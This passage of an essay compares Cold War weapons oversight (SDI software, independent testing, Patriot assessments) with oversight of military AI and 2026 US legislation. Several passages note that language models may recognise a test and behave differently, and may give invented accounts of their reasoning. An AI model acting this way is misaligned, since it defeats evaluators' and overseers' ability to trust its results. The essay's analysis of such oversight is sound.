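Officials did not correct these faults after discovering them. Kistiakowsky advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect as the best available and to review the procedures before the next one. Eisenhower told an aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he had only weeks left in office. Rathjens was astonished that Eisenhower did not dismiss Power. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that Power was unimpressed by the criticism and resolved to continue with "existing guidance".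 It also reports that McNamara obtained a revised plan in 1962 with five main options, some of which tried to spare cities, but that the plan still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. It dates the first properly limited options for presidents to the late 1970s and early 1980s.

McNamara had all the legal authority he needed and understood probability better than most generals. But a few days of briefings could prepare a civilian only to criticise the plan, and the same staff in Omaha wrote the next one.

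### Software for a war that nobody could rehearse

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Sensors would detect a Soviet launch, computers would tell the warheads from the decoys, and weapons in space and on the ground would destroy the warheads, all in about half an hour. An early official panel expected the software to contain about ten million instructions.

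David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the Navy, joined a Pentagon panel on SDI's computing in 1985. He resigned that June and sent the Pentagon eight short essays explaining why he thought nobody could write SDI software that the country could trust.

Parnas first explained why engineers can trust other complicated things. A bridge behaves smoothly. If it holds 20 tonnes and 40 tonnes, it will hold 30, so a few tests cover all the loads in between. A computer chip lacks this smoothness, but it consists mostly of copies of a few simple circuits, and engineers can test each kind thoroughly. A large program has neither advantage. Changing one digit can make it take a completely different path, and most of its parts differ from one another. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, as many as there are on-off patterns in a neural network with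 100 hidden units. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Programmers usually release a program, wait for it to fail and then repair it. This would not work for SDI, because only a full Soviet attack would present it with all its problems at once, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas added that the designers could not know what missiles and decoys the Soviet Union would use, so they could not specify exactly what the program had to do.

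John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought this went much too far. His drafts from July 1985, collected as *Computing for SDI* (1985) in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, include the addresses of two members of Congress. McCarthy argued that no law of computer science limits the size of a program that people can make reliable. He said engineers could build simulations more demanding than a real attack and use computers to check mathematical proofs that parts of the program were correct. He pointed out that AT&T's software for switching telephone calls was about as long as SDI's would be and had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He also argued that the defence could deter an attack without being perfect.

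McCarthy was right that Parnas had not proved the task impossible, but Congress needed a positive reason to expect the software to work when deciding whether to pay for a defence the country would rely on. Simulations could not fully provide that reason, because if the designers guessed wrongly about Soviet decoys, they would build the same wrong guess into the simulation and the program would pass. A proof has a similar weakness, because it shows only that a program matches its written specification.

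The telephone example was McCarthy's best argument, but telephone customers do not try to defeat the network, and engineers can repair it after a failure. In January 1990 a mistake in a software update disrupted AT&T's long-distance service for about nine hours. AT&T found the fault and restored the network the same day, but a missile defence that failed for nine hours during an attack would have been useless.

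The panel that Parnas had left reported in December 1985 and took a position between the two. It considered the software feasible if SDI consisted of many parts that worked largely on their own, so that engineers could test them separately. It also criticised the contractors for designing the weapons first and the software later. This was good engineering advice, but engineers who tested the parts separately would learn little about mistakes in how those parts shared information during an attack.

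In a spending law for 1986, Congress ordered its Office of Technology Assessment (closed in 1995) to study the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and in an accompanying report it specifically requested an assessment of the software. The office put Parnas on its advisory panel alongside executives from defence contractors, and invited SDI's chief scientist to observe. The office's *SDI* (1988) concluded that producing dependable software would be "a formidable challenge" because it would be hard to test realistically. The office thought there was a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. It also noted that the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after years of use and modification.

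A legislator could use this conclusion without deciding whether Parnas or McCarthy was the better computer scientist. It described how much confidence anyone could have before a war, and why spending more on programmers would add little to that confidence.

The public got the report late and incomplete. The office delivered a classified version in August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could publish. The Pentagon refused to release the last three chapters, which discussed how an enemy might defeat or attack the system. The office protested that the chapters contained nothing an adversary did not already know and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate".

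Computer scientists had doubted missile defence software since the 1960s, but officials took a long time to listen. Rebecca Slayton's history *Arguments That Count* tries to explain the delay. According to *The problem of missile defence*, Webber's (2014) review of the book, the Reagan administration began to take notice only when Parnas resigned. Slayton argues that experts persuade through a "disciplinary repertoire", the rules, knowledge and habits they use to separate the technical part of a problem from the political part. Physicists could use theirs to calculate how much energy a laser needed to burn through a missile, and officials accepted the number as a fact. Software engineering had hardly existed as a discipline before 1968 and had no equation for when a program becomes too complicated to trust, so a programmer's warning could sound like a political opinion.

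Slayton's explanation is persuasive, and it implies that experts answer best where their field already has settled methods, which may not be where the greatest danger lies. Webber, who chairs a group of scientists that campaigns on such issues, complains that Slayton neglects funding and lobbying. Contractors certainly had reason to prefer the physicists' questions, because those called for more research on hardware.

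The United States never built the system that Reagan described, so nobody found out whether Parnas was right. The system's cost, its technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War probably did at least as much to prevent its construction as its software did.

### The Sergeant York and the Bradley

Members of Congress had simpler complaints about weapons that the services had already bought. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Impact of Technology on Military Manpower Requirements, Readiness and Operations* (1980), Senator Sam Nunn objected that many advanced weapons "have not performed as expected" in the field and had needed expensive changes. According to the previous year's figures, an average of only 56% of the Air Force's F-15 fighters had been fit for a mission. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, replied that good technology could be "transparent", meaning that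 a soldier could use it without understanding it, as people use a pocket calculator. That is a sensible aim for the soldiers who use a weapon, but someone still has to establish that it works before Congress pays for thousands of them.

The military services did most of the checking of weapons themselves. In 1982, newspapers regularly ran stories about failed weapons tests, many of them from Pentagon insiders, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*. Senator David Pryor thought the services were like students who wrote, supervised and marked their own exam. He proposed a separate office for operational testing, in which people independent of a weapon's builders test it under realistic conditions of use. The office's director would approve the test plans, oversee the tests, analyse the raw data and report directly to the defence secretary and Congress, without the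 services reviewing the reports first. Pentagon leaders and the defence industry objected strongly, but the proposal became law in September 1983.

The new office soon had to assess the Sergeant York, an armoured vehicle with two radar-guided guns that the Army wanted to protect its tanks from aircraft and helicopters. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. The director reported that it was not "operationally effective", and in August 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled it.

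Weinberger could act on that report without understanding the gun's radar, and the testers did not need thousands of trials. Suppose a gun is meant to hit at least half of its targets, and the testers fly only ten. A gun that meets this standard has about a 1% chance of hitting no more than one. A small test can therefore expose a very bad weapon, but, like a small audit, it cannot show that a weapon seldom fails.

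Tests of the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle showed that realistic conditions matter as much as independence. The Bradley carries infantry into battle behind aluminium armour. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer who supervised tests for the Pentagon, suspected that a Soviet weapon would set off the fuel and ammunition inside. He ordered a test on a fully loaded vehicle, but the night before, soldiers replaced the ammunition with cans of water. The Stimson Center, drawing partly on Burton's own book, adds that some officials let testers use weaker weapons than the Soviet ones and aim away from anything flammable.

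Every measurement from such a test could be accurate, but a member of Congress who read only the results would see that the vehicle survived and not that the testers had put the wrong contents inside it. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring live-fire tests before full production of new armoured vehicles and certain other weapons. The testers must fire the kinds of munitions the weapon would probably face in combat, and the vehicle must contain the fuel and explosives it would normally carry. The Army later gave the Bradley thicker armour and liners to catch fragments inside the hull.

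Legislators with no training in ballistics could write this law because they knew how people had cheated. Its requirements are also easy to check, since an inspector can open a hatch and see whether the boxes hold shells or water.

An independent office can still do poor work. The Stimson Center strongly supports the office but says, citing a 1988 audit of Pentagon testing, that some directors authorised compromised tests and sent Congress incomplete or inaccurate reports. Pentagon officials have also long argued that a final test comes too late, because faults cost much more to correct once a design is finished. The Stimson Center accepts this point but warns that testers who help to develop a weapon acquire a stake in its success. Early tests and an independent final test are compatible, provided that nobody uses the early tests as a reason to skip the final one.

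### The Patriot in the Gulf War

Even after using the Patriot missile in combat, the Army could not say how well it had worked. The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later modified it to stop short-range missiles. In January and February 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews fired 158 missiles at the Scuds. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer, that the Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds.

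The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) traces how the Patriot's official success rate fell. It was 100% during the war, 96% in testimony to Congress afterwards, then 80%, then 70%. By April 1992 the Army thought the Patriot had destroyed as many as 52% of the Scuds, but it had high confidence for only 25% of the warheads. Another account gives the Army's final figure as 59%, which includes four Scuds that the Army thought the Patriot had diverted or weakened.

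The Patriot's computer had helped to create the confusion. A Patriot explodes near its target and sprays metal pellets, which are likely to destroy a Scud's warhead only within about 5 to 10 metres. If the missile detonated near the target's calculated position, the computer recorded a "probable kill". If the missile found no target, it destroyed itself and the computer recorded a miss. The computer could not detect whether a pellet had hit anything.

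The fuse could also go off at up to six times the required distance. At that distance, about one thirty-sixth as many pellets would hit the same area, because they spread out in two dimensions as they travel. The computer would still record a probable kill. The target might also be debris rather than a warhead, because Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range and they tended to break up on the way down. The committee found that crews had launched at least 45% of the Patriots at debris or false targets.

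Better records could have settled many of these cases, but Patriot units did not routinely use recording devices, apparently because the Army feared the devices might cause malfunctions. The Army's assessment therefore relied heavily on reports of damage on the ground. Nine officials from the Patriot office and related Army offices worked on the assessment with Raytheon employees, and the Army paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis.

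Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the evidence for the 70% figure and testified in April 1992 that the two main documents did not support it (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992). One was a spreadsheet compiled largely from telephone calls. In several instances, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer who kept the spreadsheet said he had never meant it as an analysis of performance. The other document, by an engineer who had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia, covered only a third of the engagements there. The engineer had often reached craters after they had been filled in. The document counted a warhead as destroyed unless somebody had found damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any.

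That last rule counted a warhead as intercepted if searchers found no crater. If ten warheads exploded on the ground and search parties found only four of the craters, the rule would credit the Patriot with six kills even if it had hit nothing.

The Army withdrew the first assessment and produced a second. In September, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed the roughly 11 of 44 engagements in which the Army had high confidence. It found strong evidence of success, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for four Scuds, or about 9% of all engagements. For the rest, about 16% of all engagements, it found only weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The 9% measures how often good evidence of success existed, though it is often taken as the Patriot's success rate. The true rate could have been higher, and GAO concluded that nobody had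 the data to establish it.

### What the television pictures showed

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that news videos could supply some of the missing evidence. He and his colleague George Lewis collected videos of 27 to 29 engagements and found no case in which the Patriot had destroyed a warhead.

Critics of the video evidence objected that television cameras are too slow. They record 30 frames a second, and a Scud travels up to about 70 metres between frames. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified to the House committee, argued that a perfect interception would therefore look like a miss, because the Scud would have flown past the explosion by the time the camera recorded it. In October 1992, GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* reported that experts in universities, industry and government considered the videos inadequate. The experts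 added that one camera could not show depth, and that the Army's own test cameras recorded 120 to 250 frames a second. GAO did not analyse the videos itself.

A panel of physicists later examined the method in detail and found most of the objections weak (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*). Postol and Lewis had measured misses by the distance the Scud moved between frames, and counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the explosion appeared at least three such distances away. Allowing one whole frame for timing error leaves a miss of at least two frames of movement, or 140 metres at 70 metres a frame. That is more than ten times the distance at which the Patriot could do harm. Viewing the scene at an angle makes distances look shorter, so the real miss would have been larger.

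Sullivan's panel also compared the total failure counts. The Army's final scores implied 18 failures in 44 engagements, while Postol and Lewis counted at least 26 failures in the filmed engagements alone. The two counts could not both be right, even if the Patriot had succeeded in every unfilmed engagement. But the panel did not remeasure the tapes itself.

Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) replied in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that the geometry mattered less than it seemed. Two of the three worked for Raytheon, and the journal had not fully peer reviewed their reply, but they identified the real weakness in the video evidence. Of 29 failures, they accepted the eight in which a Scud caused extensive ground damage. The evidence for four more was clear misses in the videos, but they argued that missiles crossing at an angle could sometimes make a hit look like a miss.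 The evidence for the other 17 was mainly flashes where a Scud landed, or a point of light that kept falling after the Patriot exploded.

Postol and Lewis took a flash to mean that the warhead had exploded. Stein and colleagues answered that a falling Scud carries so much energy that it could produce a flash even if the warhead did not explode. By the panel's own figures, the impact of an intact missile releases about 2,300 million joules, compared with 1,100 million from the explosive. The panel had argued that nearly all the warheads must have exploded, because the Army reported only four duds. Stein and colleagues said that the Army used "dud" only for warheads it had recovered reasonably intact.

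Whether the videos contradict the Army depends on the flashes. Without the 17 disputed cases, 12 failures remain, which is compatible with the Army's 18, so the critics had good reason to doubt that the videos proved a success rate near zero. But weaknesses in Postol's evidence did not strengthen the Army's, which was strong for only four Scuds. Israel's wartime defence minister and its chief of staff both said in 1993 that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over their country. The Patriot probably destroyed few warheads, though nobody can say how many.

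Investigators understood one failure much better, because they could examine the program. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there had not fired. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored one tenth as a binary number cut off after 24 digits, which made each tick about 0.000000095 seconds too short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so its clock was wrong by 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels almost 700 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place.

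Israeli crews had noticed the problem two weeks earlier, and programmers had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Parnas had warned that programmers find such mistakes through use. In a war that lasted six weeks, a correction could still protect troops from later attacks, but SDI would have had only half an hour, too little time to find and correct a mistake.

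Despite years of argument over the videos, the two sides agreed on who should study how a new weapon performed in war. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that the office in charge of the weapon and its manufacturer should never be the only ones to do so. Stein, a vice president of Raytheon, and his co-authors wrote that they agreed almost completely with the panel's broad lessons.

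## How AI compares with weapons, and the case of military AI

Officials who could not have designed a missile could still judge some weapons. Congress set up an independent test office, auditors checked the evidence for claimed hits, and a defence secretary cancelled a gun that did not work. Overseers of AI could try the same methods, but AI models differ from missiles in ways that affect how well each method would work.

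| | Complex weapons, 1960–1992 | Large AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Usual, though nobody could write an exact one for missile defence software | Possible only for narrow uses |
| Builders' understanding | Good enough to trace most faults to a part or a line of code | Partial, even at the company that trained the model |
| Ownership and access | The government paid for the weapon, owned it and could demand records | A company owns the model, and access depends on a contract or statute |
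| Realistic testing | Expensive for most weapons, impossible for a defence against a full nuclear attack | Cheap to repeat, but the model may recognise the test |
| Visibility of failure | Mixed | Often low, because a wrong answer can look like a right one |
| Rate of change | Years between major versions | Months or weeks |
| Independent experts | Few, and many needed security clearance | Many can query a commercial model, but few can examine its weights |

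A specification gives testers a standard. The Army had to state what its Sergeant York gun should be able to hit, so testers could establish that it fell short. No document lists the right response to everything people might ask of a language model, but a buyer can write a specification for one use. An air force might require a model to find 95% of the armoured vehicles in drone footage, and to mistake no more than one civilian lorry in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle. Good results against that standard would not show how well the same model summarises an intercepted conversation.

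The builders' understanding matters most after a system fails. Engineers traced the Patriot's failure at Dhahran to an error in how its computer kept time, and they could explain why their correction would work. If a neural network fails to recognise ambulances at dusk, its developer can train it on more pictures of ambulances at dusk and test it again, but may never learn what caused the failure or whether the retraining introduced a new error, such as misidentifying fire engines.

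AI can be tested many more times than a missile. Firing a missile uses it up, so testers might fire only ten. If all ten hit, the testers can be 95% confident only that the missile fails less than 26% of the time. Running a target-recognition program on 3,000 recorded scenes costs little, and if it gets them all right, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

Realism is harder to achieve, because in a real war the enemy will cover, paint and move its vehicles in ways that the recorded scenes do not include. Language models add another problem because they may detect that they are being tested, which a tank cannot do. Soldiers had to swap the Bradley vehicle's ammunition for cans of water to get a misleading result, but a model that recognises a test may produce one without anyone cheating.

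The failures of a targeting program can also be harder to see. People argued for years about whether the Patriot had hit anything, but a Scud that got through usually left some damage. If a program labels a school as a barracks, the bomb hits the building the planners chose and the pilot's video shows a success, so only someone who knows what the building was can identify the mistake.

A test report on the Bradley stayed useful for years because the Army kept the same vehicle. Suppose a realistic test of a language model takes 90 days and the supplier replaces the model every 60 days. Unless the armed forces turned down the replacements, every report would describe a model they no longer used.

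Outside experts, however, can study commercial AI much more easily than they could study weapons. Theodore Postol had to work from television pictures because he could not test-fire a Patriot missile himself. Anyone with a credit card can test a commercial language model with their own questions. But far fewer people can examine the weights of the best models, and many of them work for the companies that made the models.

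### Which remedies carry over

Independent testing should help with AI, as it did with the Sergeant York, because people who did not build a system have less to lose by reporting that it fails. AI testers will need to repeat their work far more often, so a test office that examines a system once, before full production, would be a poor model.

Dissenters need protection in AI companies, as they do in weapons programmes. David Parnas had a university career to return to when he resigned from the panel on missile defence software, but an engineer at an AI company may have most of their savings in its shares. California forbids large developers to punish employees who report concerns, but it cannot stop a damaging report from lowering the value of those shares. Dissenters may matter even more for AI than for weapons, because a model can come into use and go out of date before outsiders find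 its faults.

The most useful habit may be to check results against evidence that the system did not produce. The Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" without being able to detect a hit, and a language model can give an invented account of how it reached an answer. To check a targeting program, investigators from outside the planning staff could choose 100 of every 1,000 strikes at random and use witnesses, wreckage and later intelligence to establish what each one hit. If 5% of the strikes hit the wrong thing, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them.

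Congress would then have an error rate without anyone having to explain the program. The investigators would not be able to reach every site, and they should count the cases they can't check as unknown. The Army made the mistake of treating a lack of evidence as success when it assessed the Patriot.

Other remedies worked because the government was the buyer. The defence secretary could end the Sergeant York programme by cancelling it, but if the Pentagon refused to buy a commercial language model, the company would still sell it to everybody else. Congress could order live-fire tests of the Bradley because the Army owned the vehicles, whereas an AI developer can refuse to let anyone examine its model's weights unless a contract or a law requires it. Regulators who oversee tenant scores or chatbots therefore need legal powers of access, such as those the EU's AI Office now has. The armed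 forces can write access into a contract, which should make military AI easier to oversee, although in practice secrecy removes much of that advantage.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, who had earlier urged judges to demand explanations of AI, named this problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. She explains in Just Security that classification, thin congressional staffing and deferential courts already make national security decisions very hard to check. When officials also rely on a model that nobody can follow, even they cannot fully understand their own decisions.

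Secrecy and technical opacity are worse together than either is alone, because each blocks the usual way around the other. Outside researchers can run thousands of tests on a public model even though nobody can read it, and a member of Congress with clearance can have an expert read a secret program written in ordinary code. But few people have access to a classified neural network, so most of the researchers with the skills to test it cannot do so, and even the people with access cannot read it.

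The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book, describes how government lawyers may be unable to trace the data that a contractor used to train a program. If an agency had collected some of that data without a necessary warrant, a lawyer reviewing an operation might see the program's prediction but be unable to tell that it was based on unlawful evidence. Similar mistakes happen even without neural networks. Deeks recalls that intelligence officials misunderstood how some surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises such surveillance.

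She also describes a "double unaccountability". After a drone strike that kills civilians, secrecy can keep outsiders from learning whether the military or the CIA was responsible. If AI chose the target, outsiders would also have to work out whether to blame the operator, the engineers or the contractor. Freedom of information law does not apply to contractors.

Deeks suspects that AI will weaken two checks on the government, rivalry between agencies and leaks to the press. During the Cold War, the Navy's rivalry with the Air Force helped expose flaws in the nuclear war plan, and Pentagon insiders told newspapers about failed weapons tests. If software does the work of a large planning staff, fewer people will know enough to object.

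Deeks's main proposal is a statute on high-risk national security AI, modelled partly on the law that governs covert action. It would restrict some uses, keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and require reports to Congress. Officials would have to notify Congress of certain decisions, much as presidents must report within 48 hours when they send forces into hostilities. A new joint committee on AI would have permanent expert staff, which Congress has lacked on many technical subjects since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. She also wants agencies to review high-risk tools together before using them, and to explain publicly why they use AI and how they keep its use lawful.

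### Whether Congress could use the information

Faiza Patel, who directs a programme on liberty and national security at the Brennan Center, writes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025) that reports to Congress would be an improvement, but she doubts that members could do much with them. She asks whether legislators would need the data, an inventory of outputs, case studies or simulations, and whether they and their staff could evaluate any of it. She also points out that existing notification laws assume a distinct action, such as a covert operation that starts on a particular day, whereas software that supports battlefield commanders may run all the time.

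This is a strong objection to reporting individual outputs. A program that made 500 recommendations a day would generate 1,000 notices every 48 hours, and nobody would read them. But some events are distinct, such as a model's first use for a new purpose, its replacement by another version, or a decision to waive a safety rule. Congress already requires reports on one such event. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 defence law obliges the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, why, and for how long.

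To monitor the software's continuous work, members could ask how often officers rejected its recommendations and what share of a random sample of strikes hit the wrong target. Congress used similar error rates to regulate lie detectors in the 1980s, without settling what the machines measured. But the Pentagon would need to let someone independent collect these figures, because its own planners have an obvious interest in low ones.

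Patel is pessimistic about voluntary openness because an agency can publish an explanation so general that it reveals nothing. She would rather have Congress require the release of specific documents. Congress has done this with important opinions of the surveillance court, and the public learned how some secret programmes worked. Agencies could similarly publish unclassified summaries of their inventories of high-impact AI systems. She also wants minimum staffing for the offices that check AI from inside each agency. Chief AI officers must both promote the technology and check it. Patel considers splitting the two roles but warns that the people checking AI might then lose influence.

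Deeks acknowledges that Congress may have little interest in oversight, because both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China. This may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of expertise, since even a joint committee with excellent staff could decide not to investigate.

### Who can limit a supplier's model

Deeks hopes that technology companies will sometimes restrain the government, which needs their help. Patel thought this unlikely in July 2025, when AI companies were promoting military uses and warning against regulation. But seven months later, Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon. It wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon gave it an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) examines the law behind the ultimatum,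 a Cold War statute that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

The dispute was about permission to use Claude, and a victory for either side would not have made the model easier to inspect. A supplier can impose limits in a contract, which government lawyers can read. It can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but those refusals are encoded in the model's weights, and a commander can learn when they apply only by testing the model. The model might refuse a lawful request in the middle of an operation, or carry out a request that the company thought it had trained the model to refuse.

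A company's refusal is also a poor substitute for a law, since the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with fewer objections. Voters who dislike a supplier's limits, or think them too weak, cannot vote the supplier out.

Congress has been considering ways to learn more about what the Pentagon buys. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, its defence bill for 2027 would make contractors justify any restrictions on technical data. For an AI model, useful data would include test results and a history of changes, because the supplier's manuals might not show how often the model fails. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a separate proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Pentagon would still need the right to run its own tests, because a report covers only what someone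 chose to measure.

### AI in the planning of strikes

The Pentagon used AI extensively to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute. He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners used to ask software only for a way to destroy something, and now also ask it what to attack and which weapons to use.

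Clark explains that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check each other's work. Software may account for the same factors, but he thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision. A planning staff also leaves records, so if a lawyer objected to a target and a weapons specialist disagreed, an investigator might find their emails.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Patel notes that it does not explain what "appropriate" means or who decides. It focuses on weapons that select and attack targets, so a planning program that only lists targets for an officer to approve can fall outside it, even if the officer never changes the list.

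Some of the questions civilians asked about the 1960 nuclear war plan would still be useful. Planners who use AI also have to decide how certain they want to be of destroying each target and how many civilian deaths they will accept. An overseer can ask who chose those numbers and whether they match the orders, even if nobody can explain how the program weighed everything else.

### The House and Senate proposals

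In May 2026 a House subcommittee drafted a clause to bring planning software under the directive. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies to cover AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including which targets to attack and with what. The words "support" and "recommend" should make the clause harder to avoid than Colorado's new AI law, which applies only to AI that materially influences a decision.

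The draft leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon. It calls for "appropriate" requirements on audit trails and accountability but doesn't specify what records anyone must keep. It also lets current operations continue while officials write the new rules. Its most useful provision may be a regular report to Congress that members could follow without technical training. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would have to report which systems and uses it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

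The Senate committee's version, finished on 10 June, is more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses. The text would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

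The Senate version would also require records of the data and "logic" behind target selection. The data are easy to keep, but a neural network contains no list of reasons to record, and any reasons a language model wrote might be incomplete. The armed forces would do better to save the inputs, the model version, the output and any changes officers made, so that investigators could rerun a disputed recommendation with one fact altered.

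Neither proposal had become law by early December. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps in the protection of civilians would remain either way. Ioanes (2026) reported in late July, in *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*, that the House had passed its defence bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, when the extension of the directive to planning software was still a proposal.

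### A smaller test office

Rules on military AI will achieve little unless somebody can test the systems. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the independent test office, which Congress had created in 1983, to cut its staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. In his memorandum he predicted that this would save more than $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee testing across the 173 weapons programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. When work stopped on a support contract, the office also had trouble getting test data for about two months.

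A letter from members of the armed services committees, released in August (Senator Warren's office, 2026), gives more of GAO's figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and programmes on the list fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per post therefore rose from about two to almost six, even though the office had stopped watching a third of the programmes. The members also complain that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

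The letter's signatories oppose the cuts, and GAO relied partly on the accounts of staff who would benefit from a larger office. The findings are about capacity and risk, so they do not prove that a faulty weapon has already reached the troops. But the loss of specialists is particularly worrying for AI, because a career specialist in armoured vehicles cannot easily judge whether a language model has detected that it is being tested.

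The Senate committee would nevertheless also require the office to ensure that AI systems work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, although the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Congress may undo part of the reorganisation. The House text of 8 December has a section on the availability of the office's annual reports and on its deputy directors, whose senior posts the reorganisation eliminated.

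### What tight controls would cost

Controls on military AI can also cause deaths. A ship under attack from dozens of drones may have only seconds to respond, and some drones could get through if an officer had to approve every shot. Delaying a software update can be just as harmful, as when the correction to the Patriot's clock reached Dhahran a day late.

Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the use of AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also warned that unnecessary limits would lead to missed opportunities and would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improved. Another section of the House draft reflects the same concern, setting a goal of making new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release.

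Whether adopting new models quickly saves lives depends on how often they have serious faults. Suppose a planning program makes 100 recommendations a day, of which 1% are badly wrong, and a new model would reduce this to 0.3%. If the Pentagon tests the new model for 90 days before switching, the old one will make 63 avoidable mistakes in that time. But suppose one new model in ten has a hidden fault that raises the rate to 10%, and that testing would find it. Switching to a faulty model immediately would cause 810 extra mistakes over those 90 days. Averaged over many releases, immediate switching would add about 24 mistakes per release. If only one model in twenty had such a fault, immediate switching would instead prevent about 19 mistakes per release.

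Choosing sensibly between these policies requires records of how past models performed, which an understaffed test office will struggle to collect. The Pentagon could also reduce the delay by running the old and new models on the same live data for a few weeks while officers acted only on the old model's advice. Testers could then focus on the cases where the two models differed widely.

Some controls barely slow a system down. Requiring approval for every shot delays a ship's defences, but saving the inputs, the model version and the output mostly takes storage space. An enemy who stole those records could learn what the program tends to miss, so the armed forces would have to guard them as carefully as their target lists.
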